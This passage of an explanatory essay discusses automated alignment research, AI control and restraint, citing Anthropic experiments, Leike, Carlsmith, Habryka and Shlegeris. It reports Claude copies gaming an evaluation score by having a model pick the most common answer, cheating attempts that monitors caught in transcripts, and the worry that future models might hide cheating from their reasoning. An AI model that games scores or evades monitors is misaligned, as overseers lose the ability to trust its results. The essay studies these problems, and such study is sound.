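Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model trained a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it possibly could. Two people spent seven days refining existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000.

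The winning method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two areas the copies had not used to develop it. But it made no statistically significant difference on one of Anthropic's production models. The copies also tried to game the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

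In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between each model's score and a perfect one. For deception, its methods averaged 85%, while proposals from six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. The comparison favours Claude, because it could test and revise its methods more than 150 times and the human researchers could not revise theirs. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

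In the result most relevant to the second stage, a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Anthropic did not test whether the gains from these methods survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is part of what persistence requires. Some failures may also be so rare that no test for them exists.

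Monitoring helped make this research usable. One AI monitor read each method before Claude ran it, and another found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. This is some evidence for Xu's view that oversight lets people use imperfect systems productively, and it shows that oversight can catch ordinary cheating as well as scheming. Anthropic believes it caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, though future models might not.

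Both experiments support Carlsmith's optimism about empirical research, but they provide little evidence about the mistakes Wentworth fears. Anthropic chose the first problem because it had a single objective score, and warned that most alignment problems are not so neat. Jan Leike is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*, where he describes a human-level automated alignment researcher as "in sight". He reports that during 2025 Claude took over almost all the writing of research code and most of the reading of transcripts. These are large parts of a researcher's job, though people can check this work more easily than a theory of how to align a superintelligence.

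A researcher who accepts Wentworth's diagnosis could therefore work on evaluating research. Suppose early systems offer a correct solution to second-stage alignment 30% of the time, and reviewers learn to reject half of the wrong ones without rejecting any correct ones. If developers refuse to build a superintelligence after a rejection, the chance of second-stage failure falls from 70% to 35%. Raising the share of correct solutions from 30% to 65% would reduce that risk by the same amount. But better evaluation is useful only if developers are prepared to wait, which may be hard if competitors are close behind.

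### Can safeguards buy time?

Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, names three things that a civilisation needs to handle AI safely:

- safety progress, the ability to develop more capable systems safely
- risk evaluation, the ability to tell how dangerous a system or a next step would be
- capability restraint, the ability to hold back when the next step is unsafe

He also describes waystations, milestones that make the rest of the journey easier, such as safe AI labour and a global pause in AI development. Safeguards contribute to safety progress because they let people use more capable systems safely. They give people more time only if developers use the extra safety to be more cautious instead of immediately building something more powerful.

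Supporters of control expect safeguards to provide more time by delaying an AI takeover and making it easier for developers to stall. They think this time would be especially valuable once powerful systems exist, because researchers could study those systems directly and more easily make the case for a pause. Oliver Habryka doubts that control would provide much time with today's means of coordination. He thinks the hard part is working out how controlled systems could help bring about a moratorium or solve the difficult parts of alignment, and he had seen little work on either.

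Another commenter fears that safeguards could speed up the race to build AI by making AI systems more useful and therefore more profitable. A supporter of control replied that the research he was excited about was unlikely to have much economic value. He conceded that safeguards might become an excuse for building larger systems, but thought that developers would otherwise find another excuse.

A rough calculation shows how much time matters. Suppose each extra year before superintelligence raises second-stage success by 5 points. A one-point improvement in monitoring that affected the second stage only through timing would then have to delay superintelligence by a little over two months to help as much as a one-point improvement in second-stage success. If it instead brought superintelligence forward by six days, the loss would cancel its entire first-stage benefit. The 5-point figure is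 only a guess. At 1 point a year, the required delay would be about eleven months, and four weeks of acceleration would cancel the first-stage benefit.

Shlegeris answers the earlier worry that safeguards might remove early warnings by replying that the same objection applies to alignment research, and that safeguards may catch a system attempting something harmful. A documented attempt that failed would be a much less harmful warning than a disaster. It is less certain that such a warning would persuade people to slow down, and Carlsmith treats restraint as necessary even if automated alignment research succeeds. He considers it extremely dangerous to rush that research while AI capabilities are growing explosively. By March 2026 he was working at Anthropic, and he wrote a separate essay on restraint, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, in a personal capacity.
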